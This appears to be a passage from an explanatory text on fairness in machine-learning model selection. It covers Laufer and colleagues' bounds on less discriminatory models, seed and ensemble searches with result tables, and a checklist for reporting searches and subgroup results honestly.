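Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine how far such a search can go. If two groups differ in how many people repay their loans, a perfectly accurate model must approve them at different rates. For less accurate models, the conflict may disappear. They define a model's utility as its true positive rate minus $\lambda$ times its false positive rate, where $\lambda$ reflects the cost of a false positive. If group 1 has the higher repayment rate, a model with equal approval rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the original's utility is no higher than

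$$U^* = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right)(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would and wouldn't repay, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the groups' repayment rates. Suppose each group has 500 people, their repayment rates are 60% and 40%, and $\lambda$ is 1. Then $U^*$ is 0.8. A model with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 15% has a utility of 0.7, which is below $U^*$, so by the formula it's possible to remove the disparity without losing utility.

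Finding such a model is harder, because building it directly would require knowing who will repay. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But they also show that a fast method can get as close to the best answer as desired when it has full information about the population. In practice, the need for the result to hold for new applicants is a more serious limit.

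Training many good models doesn't guarantee finding the fairest decisions either. There are over 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 qualified applicants, but models trained on the same data may keep choosing similar people. In a healthcare case study, *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that samples of equally good models missed many of the less discriminatory ways to allocate places. One reason is that biased data can make every good model rate some qualified people as risky.

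A broader search may help. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing different types of model, which can take fewer resources than tuning one type extensively. They demonstrate the approach on US mortgage data from 2021.

### Several seeds and ensembles

Developers can also look for a smaller disparity by training the same configuration repeatedly. Laufer and colleagues tested this by retraining models with new seeds or on random resamples of the training data. They chose the model with the smallest gap in selection rates on evaluation data from each set of 100, then compared its gap with the set's average gap on separate test data.

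| Dataset and model | What changed | Change in disparity | Change in utility | How often the choice was also best on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 points | −0.011 | 73% |
| Census income, logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Census income, random forest | Seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Census income, random forest | Training sample | −1.0 points | +0.012 | 37% |
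| German credit, same four searches | Seed or sample | −1.4 to +0.2 points | −0.006 to +0.003 | 0.4% to 1.8% |

On the census data, the choice reduced the disparity every time, though not by much when only the seed varied. On the much smaller German credit dataset, it found the best model about as often as picking one of the 100 at random would (1% of the time). The researchers report that the census reductions are statistically significant, but they repeated the selection on a single split of the data, so their intervals don't include the uncertainty from the test set's limited size.

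Choosing the best seed helps only if the differences between runs are real. Training several seeds is useful either way, because a developer can then compare configurations by their average subgroup results instead of by a single run, which may be lucky or unlucky.

Another response to run-to-run variation is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. This should make individual predictions much more stable, so a patient's estimated risk would depend less on the order of the training images. But stability doesn't necessarily help a group that the models serve badly. Suppose 25 models vote on each case, and their errors are independent:

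| Accuracy of each model on the group | Pattern of errors | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Every case has a 60% chance of being right | About 85% |
| 60% | All models get the same 60% of cases right | 60% |
| 40% | Every case has a 40% chance of being right | About 15% |

Voting corrects mistakes that only a few of the models make, but it reinforces mistakes that most of them make. The third row matters because models can fall below 50% accuracy on their worst group, as they did on CheXpert. An ensemble could lower accuracy on that group while raising the average, so developers should check each group's results before and after combining the models.

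Ensembles also don't remove the need to choose. Jain and colleagues found that theirs didn't represent the full range of equally good allocations. They describe a proposal by Cooper and colleagues for ensembles that make no prediction when their models disagree too much. That could protect patients from arbitrary decisions, but if predictions are less stable for one group, more people in that group will get no prediction. A developer using this method should report how often the ensemble makes no prediction in each group.

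### What to report

Readers can't judge a model's subgroup results without knowing how many alternatives the developer tried. A useful account of the search would include:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Search space | The types of model, the hyperparameters and their ranges, and any settings copied from earlier work |
| Number of trials | Every configuration trained, including abandoned ones, and why the search stopped |
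| Selection rule | The metric, the groups, and any weight or limit, with the reasons for choosing them |
| Seeds | The number per configuration, the spread of results, and how the developer chose the final run |
| Subgroup results | Accuracy and types of error for each group, with the number of cases and an interval |
| Final test | Where the data came from, and whether they influenced any earlier choice |

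The report of a search should include any settings copied from earlier work, because someone else tuned them. A developer might try only five configurations around a popular ImageNet recipe, but the recipe itself may be the product of thousands of trials.

Reporting intervals helps stop readers from treating a small group's score as exact. If a model detects 40 of 50 real cases, its TPR is 80%, but the 95% interval is roughly 67% to 89%. Weerts and colleagues recommend that automated systems warn users when they have too little data to support a conclusion about fairness.

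The reoffending task shows why the final test matters. Fairband's chosen models had an average fairness score of 97.0 on validation data but only 41.6 on test data. Cruz and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the small dataset and to a threshold that allowed a false positive rate of only 2%. Among 1,000 people who didn't reoffend, that would be 20 false positives, so the score could change substantially if a few of them came from one racial group instead of another. The search then picked the models that this chance variation helped most. Fairband still beat Hyperband, which scored 24.1 on the test data, but someone who saw only the validation score would think Fairband had almost eliminated the disparity.

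Selective reporting can have the same effect without a long search. There are many fairness metrics and many ways to divide people into groups, so a developer can usually find a comparison that looks good. If ten unrelated comparisons each have a 5% chance of looking good by luck, there's about a 40% chance that at least one will. Laufer and colleagues cite a warning about "D-hacking", in which firms manipulate the fairness improvements they report. A final test guards against this only if the developer chooses the groups and metrics beforehand and publishes all the results.

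A paper should also make clear which data guided the search. *FairRF* (2026) describes a search that returns a Pareto front of random forests. It states in one place that the search scores candidates on validation data, and in another that it scores them on test data. If the search used test data, the reported results are probably too favourable.

If a model fails the final test and its developer searches again, the old test set becomes part of the selection process, and the next model needs new test data. Collecting those data for a rare group may take longer than the search itself, so it makes sense to set aside enough cases before training begins.
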